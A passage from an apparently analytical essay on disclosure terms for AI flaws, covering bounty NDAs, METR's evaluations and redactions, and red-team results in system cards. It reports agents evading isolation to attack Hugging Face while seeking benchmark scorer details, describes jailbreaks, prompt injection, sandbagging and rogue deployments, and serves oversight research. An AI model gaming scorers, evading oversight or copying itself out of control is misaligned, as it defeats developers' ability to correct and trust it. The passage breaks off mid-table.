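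The study could not randomly assign which bugs became public, and those that did may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how fast vendors work. It measured patching speed, not how many users attackers harmed between disclosure and patch. The data are also from 2010 or earlier. Still, a factor of nearly two and a half is large, and it fits Project Zero's later finding that one vendor's response time to the team's reports on the same product improved by 40 per cent over seven years.

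Repeating the study for AI models would require the dates of many reports, fixes and disclosures. Private bounties produce those dates, but participants can't publish them.

### Software has secrecy too

Comparing AI developers only with CERT/CC and Project Zero would be unfair, because those two are the most open part of software security. Much paid bug-hunting happens under NDAs. In 2020 Bugcrowd told the trade publication CSO that 90 per cent of its bounty programs were private and invitation-only. On its public programs, Bugcrowd offers coordinated disclosure, but all parties must agree on the date and how much detail to release.

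CSO's investigation also set out the case that bounties buy silence. Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the videoconferencing program Zoom that affected millions of Mac users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd, with an NDA attached. He turned it down, gave the company 90 days to fix the flaw, and published when it missed the deadline. Zoom fixed the flaw after widespread bad press. Kevin Finisterre likewise turned down $30,000 from the drone maker DJI because of an NDA.

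According to CSO, PayPal offered safe harbour only to people who reported through its private program on HackerOne and accepted that program's NDA. Someone who found a bug by chance and wanted no money still had to agree to confidentiality or give up that protection.

Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive who co-wrote the international standard on vulnerability disclosure (ISO 29147), told CSO that making nondisclosure a condition of reporting breaks the standard's process, which is meant both to collect reports and to get guidance to the people affected. Moussouris runs a bounty consultancy, so she has a business interest in the subject, but she also pointed out that she would profit if HackerOne did well.

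The platforms reply that private programs give hesitant companies a way to start. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, told CSO that some organisations have legal, regulatory or policy concerns about accepting reports from everyone, and that working privately with a few hackers first helps them build the relationship. HackerOne had just removed a client, the online voting company Voatz, for the first time, and Rice said HackerOne would drop clients that took unreasonable action against researchers. Bugcrowd says it tries to talk clients out of nondisclosure on public programs but will support it if they insist. Russchen, in *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs*, calls "Default to Disclosure" a HackerOne value and cites more than 6,000 published reports.

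Rice's argument is a reasonable explanation of why a company might begin with an NDA, since a company that hears from ten researchers in private is better off than one that hears from nobody. It doesn't explain why the NDA should stay in force after the flaw is fixed. Bugcrowd's preference for disclosure on public programs applied to only about a tenth of its bounties, if its 2020 figure is right.

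Paying for a finding doesn't require keeping it secret indefinitely either. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. binreaper quotes the initiative's policy, which gives vendors 120 days and rules out keeping a purchased vulnerability secret because the vendor doesn't want to deal with it.

An AI developer could therefore defend its private bounty as normal software practice, and it would be partly right. But the AI field mostly lacks the option to test and report flaws outside such a program. A software researcher who dislikes a bounty's terms can usually test a copy of the product on her own machine and take the bug to CERT/CC, which advises reporters to consider the legal implications of any NDA before they report. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased model with some safeguards removed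 can do so only on the developer's terms.

### Which differences between bugs and model flaws matter

Developers sometimes have good reason to say that a model differs from ordinary software. Whether a particular difference justifies longer secrecy depends on what they want to keep secret and for how long.

A jailbreak rarely comes from one faulty line of code. To fix it, the developer can train the model further on the behaviour it wants or add a filter, often a smaller model that blocks suspicious prompts and answers. A filter can be ready quickly, but a crude one will also block legitimate questions from biology students. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test the whole model again. For some flaws, this work would justify a disclosure deadline of more than 45 or even 90 days. Software rules already allow for slow fixes by moving the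 disclosure date, as with the 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

OpenAI can change a safeguard on its own servers, and users of that service get the change without installing anything. Project Zero allows an extra 30 days for people to install patches, which hosted models mostly don't need. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have, so a jailbreak may keep working on those copies indefinitely. An agreement that allowed publication only after every copy was fixed would then prevent publication permanently. The people running those copies also need to know about the flaw, since only they can add a filter.

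The best argument for keeping AI flaws more secret than software flaws is that an AI finding can save an attacker more work. Project Zero's reports usually leave an attacker with a lot to do, while a working jailbreak may only need to be copied and pasted. Software attackers can also compare a patched program with the old version and work out what the bug was, so secrecy after a patch gains the vendor little. Attackers can't make that comparison with a hosted model whose files they have never seen. Keeping a dangerous prompt confidential long after the fix can therefore make sense, particularly if a paraphrase might still work.

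Knowing that a jailbreak exists gives attackers some encouragement, because it shows that the search can succeed, even though it gives them no method. This could matter for a model that had withstood every earlier attempt. Delaying disclosure by some weeks while the developer works on a fix seems fair. Willis makes a similar judgement about software, hoping that the industry now accepts that the mere existence of vulnerabilities is neither surprising nor alarming.

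Model outputs are usually partly random, so the same prompt can fail in one run and work in the next. If a reported jailbreak works 5 per cent of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then close a valid report as impossible to reproduce. If a jailbreak fails 20 times in a row after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). It takes about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

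Extra runs take hours or days for a developer with its own computers, so they justify at most a slightly longer deadline. Software also has intermittent bugs, such as those that appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and CERT/CC and Project Zero have no separate secrecy rule for them. Uncertain results are a reason to publish the number of runs, so that others can judge what "fixed" means.

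Longpre and colleagues describe AI researchers asking them where to report flaws that several developers share. The answer was often several separate reporting systems with different forms. Software security has the same problem and no settled solution. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with trusted parties who can help, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the bug. Project Zero generally refuses requests for early access because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

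When a jailbreak works on models from three developers, they may well need longer to fix it than one would, which is a good reason to ask outsiders to wait until all three are ready. But the shared flaw is also a reason against an NDA with a single developer. If the NDA stops the tester from warning the other two, their users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the jailbreak. Under Project Zero's policy, the other vendors at least learn of the bug when the deadline arrives.

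A flaw in an AI product can lack both a clear owner and a public identifier. Suppose a coding assistant built on Anthropic's Claude reads a web page with hidden instructions and deletes a user's files. Anthropic could have trained the model to ignore the instructions, and the assistant's maker could have required the user's approval before any deletion, so each has some reason to send the tester to the other. If the assistant also has an ordinary software bug, someone may assign that bug a CVE number. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions fits the usual idea of a vulnerability much less well, since no attacker is involved. HackerOne, for example, defines a vulnerability as a software bug that would allow an attacker to violate an expressed security policy.

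The security professionals whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted AI flaw reports to be compatible with CVE. Without a common number, four testers under four NDAs can report the same jailbreak without ever learning that the others found it, and a reader of two papers may count one flaw twice. Unclear ownership doesn't justify secrecy, because a deadline can allow for the few weeks it may take to sort out. The lack of identifiers is a reason to publish more. CERT/CC's rule on numbering would transfer quite easily to AI. The developer would have the first chance to number a flaw, and an outside body would do it if the developer declined.

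### The same report on two calendars

Suppose the tester in the hypothetical biology case reports her prompt on 2 March 2026, and the developer adds an effective filter on 18 April. One column of the table shows what would happen under Project Zero's timetable, unchanged, and the other shows what would happen under an NDA with no end date. The tester never publishes the prompt in either case.

| Date | 90-day deadline | NDA with no end date |
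|---|---|---|
| 2 March, day 0 | She sends the prompt and states a deadline of 31 May | She sends the prompt |
| 9 March, day 7 | She announces that she has reported a flaw in this model | She says nothing |
| 18 April, day 47 | The developer adds the filter, and she tests it | The developer adds the filter, and may or may not tell her |
| 18 May, day 77 | She publishes the type of flaw, the success rates before and after, and the dates | She says nothing |
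| 5 December, day 278 | Her account has been public for more than six months | She still needs the developer's permission |

Because the model runs on the developer's servers, she could reasonably drop the 30 days for installing patches and publish on 18 April. If the developer had missed the 31 May deadline but promised a filter by 14 June and delivered it, she would have published her account on 30 June. If the developer had replied on 22 March that its policy allowed the answers, she could have published the disagreement then, still without the prompt.

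None of these changes would affect the NDA column. The developer could publish the finding itself at any point, perhaps sooner than the tester would have. If it didn't, an outsider reading the public record in December could not tell whether the developer had fixed the flaw in 47 days or had never opened the report.

Until 18 May, the short notice of 9 March is the only information the public gets under the deadline but not under the NDA. Under both, the developer has the same 47 days to build its filter, and the prompt stays confidential throughout. In this case, an NDA with no end date therefore adds very little protection against attackers and mainly prevents disclosure after the fix.

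## Agreeing publication rights for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has bargaining power that a bounty applicant usually lacks, because a developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims needs a reputable reviewer, and few organisations qualify. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has agreed terms with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it often publishes what it agreed to. Its engagements between August 2025 and November 2026 are probably the best public evidence of how these negotiations go.

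### What the two sides bargain over

The evaluator mainly wants access, which can include an unreleased model, internal documents, staff interviews, or a model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem). The developer mainly wants to limit what the evaluator can examine and publish. It can narrow the scope, meaning the questions and dates the evaluator may look into. It can also insist on approving publication or settle for notice, and it can ask for the right to redact particular passages. They must also agree on payment and on whether the developer can withdraw partway through without the public finding out.

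A concession on one of these terms may achieve little if another term cancels it. For example, a narrow scope can have the same effect as redaction, because evaluators will have no findings to publish on questions they agreed not to investigate.

METR can refuse bad terms more easily than most evaluators because it doesn't need the developers' money. It runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it uses a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which developers normally charge for model use.

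An outside evaluator can also work without an agreement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved no company. An evaluator who works this way has no contract that could delay the report, but can't interview the developer's staff or test a model before its release. Developers get most of their bargaining power from controlling this access.

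METR's own rules add to the secrecy. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and staff may not comment on a developer using non-public information. According to the policy, even confirming that METR lacks access to something can give information away. A reader who asks METR's staff what a developer removed from a report is therefore unlikely to learn more than general categories.

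### GPT-5, August 2025

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release under an NDA, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had good access for the time, including to the model's reasoning, which it used AI to review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this review with catching many cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

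OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that have to hold for the test results to be meaningful, and its answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR later gave Anthropic a similar checklist, which covered, for example, whether the developer had trained the model to conceal a capability.

The report appeared on 7 August 2025. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had left out:

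- further details and specific language about the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a report of this kind, which METR had not intended as robust oversight.

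His account is believable, partly because OpenAI had little reason to object to the conclusions. METR later summarised them as finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. So nobody has seen how OpenAI would have used its approval right on an alarming report. The missing checklist details are more of a problem, because METR relied on the answers and readers can't judge how specific they were.

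OpenAI kept the approval requirement for later models. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 carry the same note, which names OpenAI's communications and legal team as the reviewer. Lawyers are an obvious choice to check a report for confidential information, but communications staff usually look after a company's public image, so their role gives readers some reason to wonder whether the review covered more than confidentiality.

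OpenAI gave METR more access over the same period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI still had the same right to approve the resulting report.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 METR published reviews of two developers' own safety work. One covered OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models. The other covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a misaligned model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed.

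Anthropic gave METR both the complete report and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on the difference. Readers of a redacted document usually can't judge whether the redactions are justified, but METR, an outside evaluator, could because it had read the missing text.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed that report's redactions on four criteria. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

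| Criterion | What METR asked | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively small cuts, on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons right? | Yes, the cuts concerned misuse risks or commercially sensitive details | Mostly, though METR would have added "operational security" to one label |
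| Balancing test | Is the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to METR's view of the report's claims? | Only those on the scale-up in training and on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The balancing test is the hardest of these for an outsider to check, because it depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to a company's commercial interests. Materiality is narrower, since METR can say with some authority whether a passage changed its own view, even if another reader might have found the passage more important.

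METR's review also led Anthropic to disclose more to the public. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted material on how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models. Anthropic then added that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in training compute and some details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

METR's questions turned up at least one mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model trained to write acceptable-looking reasoning may hide its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against employees' own accounts, but it had interviewed only one employee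 by the time it published, though it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Both reviews went through Anthropic's publication review under a mutual NDA. METR understood informally that the 2025 review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic did not change the text. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

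Anthropic also had a general right to veto the March review. It did not do so, even though METR criticised parts of the report fairly sharply. For example, METR objected to Anthropic's heavy reliance on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. That made a veto harder to use, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

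Developers can also affect a review by answering criticisms before the review is published. After seeing METR's first draft, Anthropic revised its risk report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. METR published both versions and recommended the earlier one. Readers can compare the two to see which criticisms Anthropic answered, which they could not have done with only the final version.

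Some of those answers stayed private. METR had questioned Anthropic's analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause in private correspondence and METR withdrew the objection, but readers don't know what the explanation was. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic's report should have included each piece of information from this correspondence.

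The same gap was larger in May 2026, when METR reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions this time, but the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal monitoring, and only summarised the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. METR's four criteria apply to passages that a developer has written and then removed, so a developer can avoid them by writing less.

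### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR next tried assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

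METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and described this as notice. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

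This was an improvement on the approval OpenAI had required for GPT-5, because a company could complain about METR's conclusions but could not stop METR from publishing them.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. And they could make a silent exit, leaving the pilot for any reason at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and two leave after reading unfavourable private reports. The public would see a report on four companies and have no way of knowing about the other two. If the two that left had the weakest safeguards, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

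A company's option to withdraw silently can affect negotiations even if no company uses it, because an evaluator who presses too hard over a redaction risks losing the company's whole contribution. Still, METR may have needed to offer the option to get all four companies to take part in a pilot with no established template. If companies may withdraw, the evaluator could at least ask for the right to publish how many did, without naming them.

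METR was unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected the report. It said it needed a relatively strong reason to contest a redaction and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

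The omitted claims are probably the least worrying of these, because most careful authors would drop a weakly supported claim that is beside the point. The high bar for contesting redactions matters more, because it suggests that METR accepted some redactions it would have challenged if objecting carried no risk. METR also says that it noted redactions in the text only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that companies removed some interesting supporting details that fell below this threshold.

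A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May 2026, when a company could decline to take part with few consequences. Companies may need evaluators more now. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to partner with external auditors or evaluators. A company that made this pledge needs some evaluator, but it can still choose one that asks for less than METR does.

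### OpenAI and Hugging Face, August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark began communicating with one another without permission. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the benchmark's automated scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

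Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so the report mostly covers one week. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in credits on the analysis.

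The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for what investigations of this kind should cover. The agreement's first six questions closely match questions in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement omits three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be addressed.

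METR's review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remediation. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from METR about what happened, but have to rely on OpenAI or Hugging Face to learn whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigation, but METR did not see the report before publication and had no remit to confirm its claims.

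OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. This right was very broad because almost all the evidence came from inside OpenAI. The company limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the omitted extracts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

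OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and in response METR corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says it knew throughout that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They objected especially to the dates, because OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the breach of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. They also complained that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents and had to do much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Some argued that nobody should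 call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and refuse access next time. One proposal was to require investigations by law and give investigators access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

METR acknowledged several of these limits in its report, including that GPT-5.6 Sol often interpreted the agents' behaviour too charitably and that METR couldn't rule out deception in the analysis. It still called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the same phrase, citing the interviews with OpenAI staff and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. The two endorsements count as roughly one opinion, since Greenblatt worked on the investigation and both organisations have an interest in further access.

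There is good evidence on how complete METR's data was. OpenAI first offered two days on site and a selection of about 285 transcripts. When METR pointed out gaps, the company invited the team back twice and provided far more data. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages between agents and looked for the transcript behind each. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This check is stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

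The critics are right about the scope, which seems to have done more damage than the redactions. OpenAI let METR publish the unflattering finding that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had organised an attack on another company. But METR could not have reported on safeguards it had agreed not to examine, however much editorial freedom it had. The arrangement may be a good precedent for early access and for sharing transcripts, but other developers could also cite it to justify choosing the questions themselves.

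### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic, November 2026

METR had much more time for its next major assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They put in roughly 140 days of work, compared with at most 18 at OpenAI. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

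On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

Anthropic says it can't release all the information relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It presented outside evaluation as a substitute for full publication, in which evaluators would see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

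In November the public got METR's conclusions but much less of the evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

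METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Anthropic has a serious reason to keep the evidence secret. If the evidence included methods that speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals move faster too, which is one of the outcomes METR worries about. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

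There is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply protecting its reputation. In its public risk report in August, it had said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

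The public learned of this difference because METR had read both versions and Anthropic let it discuss them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared alongside the main assessment, also disagreed with the company on substance. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold at the time.

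Only some of the evidence for the main estimate is public. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The remaining evidence could help readers choose within that range, but most of the best of it is redacted.

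METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Someone else's reading is harder to trust when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might well have reached a different conclusion. The redactions prevent outsiders from interpreting the evidence themselves.

### What improved, and what a redaction statement can prove

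The table compares the terms of the five engagements and what METR disclosed about removals. METR took no payment for any of them.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | Could the developer block publication? | What METR disclosed about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's checklist answers | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the report | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts and context on an interim report |
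| Sabotage risk reviews, October 2025 and March 2026 | Anthropic's unredacted reports, an internal review and answers to questions | Publication review in 2025, and an explicit veto in 2026 | No changes in 2025, and one reworded criticism in 2026 |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | No, but each could redact its own information or leave silently | Nothing else important to the conclusions, though some supporting details went without a note |
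| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and OpenAI researchers | The published terms mention only redaction | Most verbatim reasoning, some figures and context on the main model |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data, staff and Anthropic's private risk report | The published terms mention only redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

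The clearest improvement is that developers gave up some of their power to block whole reports. A company with a veto can hide an unwelcome conclusion, but an evaluator can normally still state its view in a redacted report. METR also gained deeper access and clearer rights to tell readers about redactions. These gains were uneven, because OpenAI still required approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol report a month after the Frontier Risk Report had appeared without such approval.

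Developers kept control over other terms. OpenAI set the dates of the Hugging Face investigation and excluded remediation from it. METR still depended on the companies' goodwill for its next round of access. Neither of METR's sabotage reviews gives a date after which the redacted passages could be published, so the redactions could last indefinitely, like a bounty NDA with no end date.

More access did not bring a proportionate increase in published evidence. METR saw far more at Anthropic in 2026 than OpenAI had shown it in 2025, but a much larger share of the important evidence stayed private. This may be partly unavoidable, since a developer that shows an evaluator its most sensitive information will want to redact more of it. An evaluator who wants to publish the evidence might do better to agree beforehand that a few measurements will be published whatever the results.

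A redaction statement is an evaluator's account of material that the reader can't see. The statement on the Hugging Face report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. If METR is honest and competent, this is good evidence that the missing passages wouldn't overturn its findings. The statement also puts METR's reputation at risk, because an employee or a later leak could show it to be wrong.

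The statement can't show that the conclusions are correct, since the evaluator may have misread what it saw. It also can't cover documents that the developer never provided, or questions outside the agreed scope. METR's statement on the Hugging Face report could be accurate even if OpenAI's remediation had failed, because METR never examined the remediation. "Important to our conclusions" is also a narrower test than "important to the public". A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model might care a lot about a detail that made no difference to METR's view of catastrophic risk.

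A statement that discloses important redactions can be more useful than one that reports none. In its November statement, METR warned readers that they can't check most of the best evidence for its estimate, and gave Anthropic's reason. The statement on the Frontier Risk Report disclosed no important redactions, but it was compatible with unmarked cuts, a high bar for contesting them, and the possibility that another company had left without anyone outside knowing. METR described those limits in a separate account of its process, which is worth reading before relying on the redaction statement.

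## Checking red-team results in a system card

METR writes its own reports, so readers can compare them with the developer's. The work of bounty participants and contracted experts often appears only in the system card, which the developer can revise after release.

The results can also be hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers what was then the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. Some of its jailbreak results are in a chapter on robustness, and others are much later, under safeguards. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. Among other changes, it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and removed a plot "to reduce confusion". Anyone who quotes a card should note the date and read the change log.

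These questions cover most of what a reader needs from the red-team parts:

1. Which version did people test, and which safeguards were on?
2. Who tested it, with what access and for how long?
3. How many attempts did they make?
4. What had to happen for a result to count as a finding?
5. How many findings were there, and what happened to each?
6. Which findings appear only as examples?
7. Has anyone else published an account of the same tests?

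If the card doesn't include the answer to a question, it is best to write "not stated." A sentence such as "external experts tested the model extensively" doesn't answer any of these questions, though it sounds as if it answers several.

### What the percentages measure

OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against Astra without the filters that protect the finished product. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent.

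OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier models, so a low score for an earlier model was expected. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol used to answer 94 per cent of dangerous biology questions. The filters would also have applied to customers. The improvement is probably real, since half the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. But its size depends heavily on how OpenAI built the test.

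OpenAI describes this prompt set without giving its size, but readers can estimate it from the 95 per cent confidence intervals. If a rate is *p* and the interval extends *w* on either side, the number of prompts is roughly 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*². On severe violence, GPT-5.5 refused 38.0 per cent of prompts, with an interval from 33.1 to 43.0, so *w* is 0.0495 and the number of prompts is about 370. The formula treats every prompt as independent, but prompts from the same attacker model may well resemble one another, so the set could be less informative than 370 unrelated prompts.

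An average per prompt also doesn't account for attackers trying again. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own tests of this, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the time. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimate was 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

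The 99.79 and 8.5 per cent figures come from different attacks, so they don't conflict. Even at OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21 per cent, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵).

### Who tested Astra, and what counted as a finding

Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra with its safeguards in place and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI describes their access fairly well. The testers had an interface that showed blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which ordinary product access does not show.

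To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model able to do the task. OpenAI included the second condition because some jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse, which limits their use to an attacker. For cybersecurity, it measured the loss of ability with ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The definition is sensible, but testers could have found any number of lesser jailbreaks that don't meet it. OpenAI says it tracks findings and fixes throughout the testing, so it presumably has a list of them.

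OpenAI doesn't name the four organisations or say how many hours they worked or how many attempts they made, so readers can't tell whether the result reflects 40 hours of work or 4,000. The company has published such figures before, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biology safeguards across three campaigns.

OpenAI gives more detail about its own automated searches. Part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 graphics processors for just over eight days. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it "implemented mitigations" and is still testing them, but it does not give the number of jailbreaks or their success rate after the mitigations.

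The internal searches had access to the model's chain of thought and to OpenAI's safeguard policies, so outsiders might have needed much longer to find the same jailbreaks. But a large amount of computing doesn't guarantee varied attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. Its methods have improved since then, but a reader can't tell from GPU-hours how varied the attacks were.

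The table applies the questions to five of the tests in the Astra card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran one of them, using a set of harmful and harmless biology requests.

| Test | What was tested | Effort | Result | What happened to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
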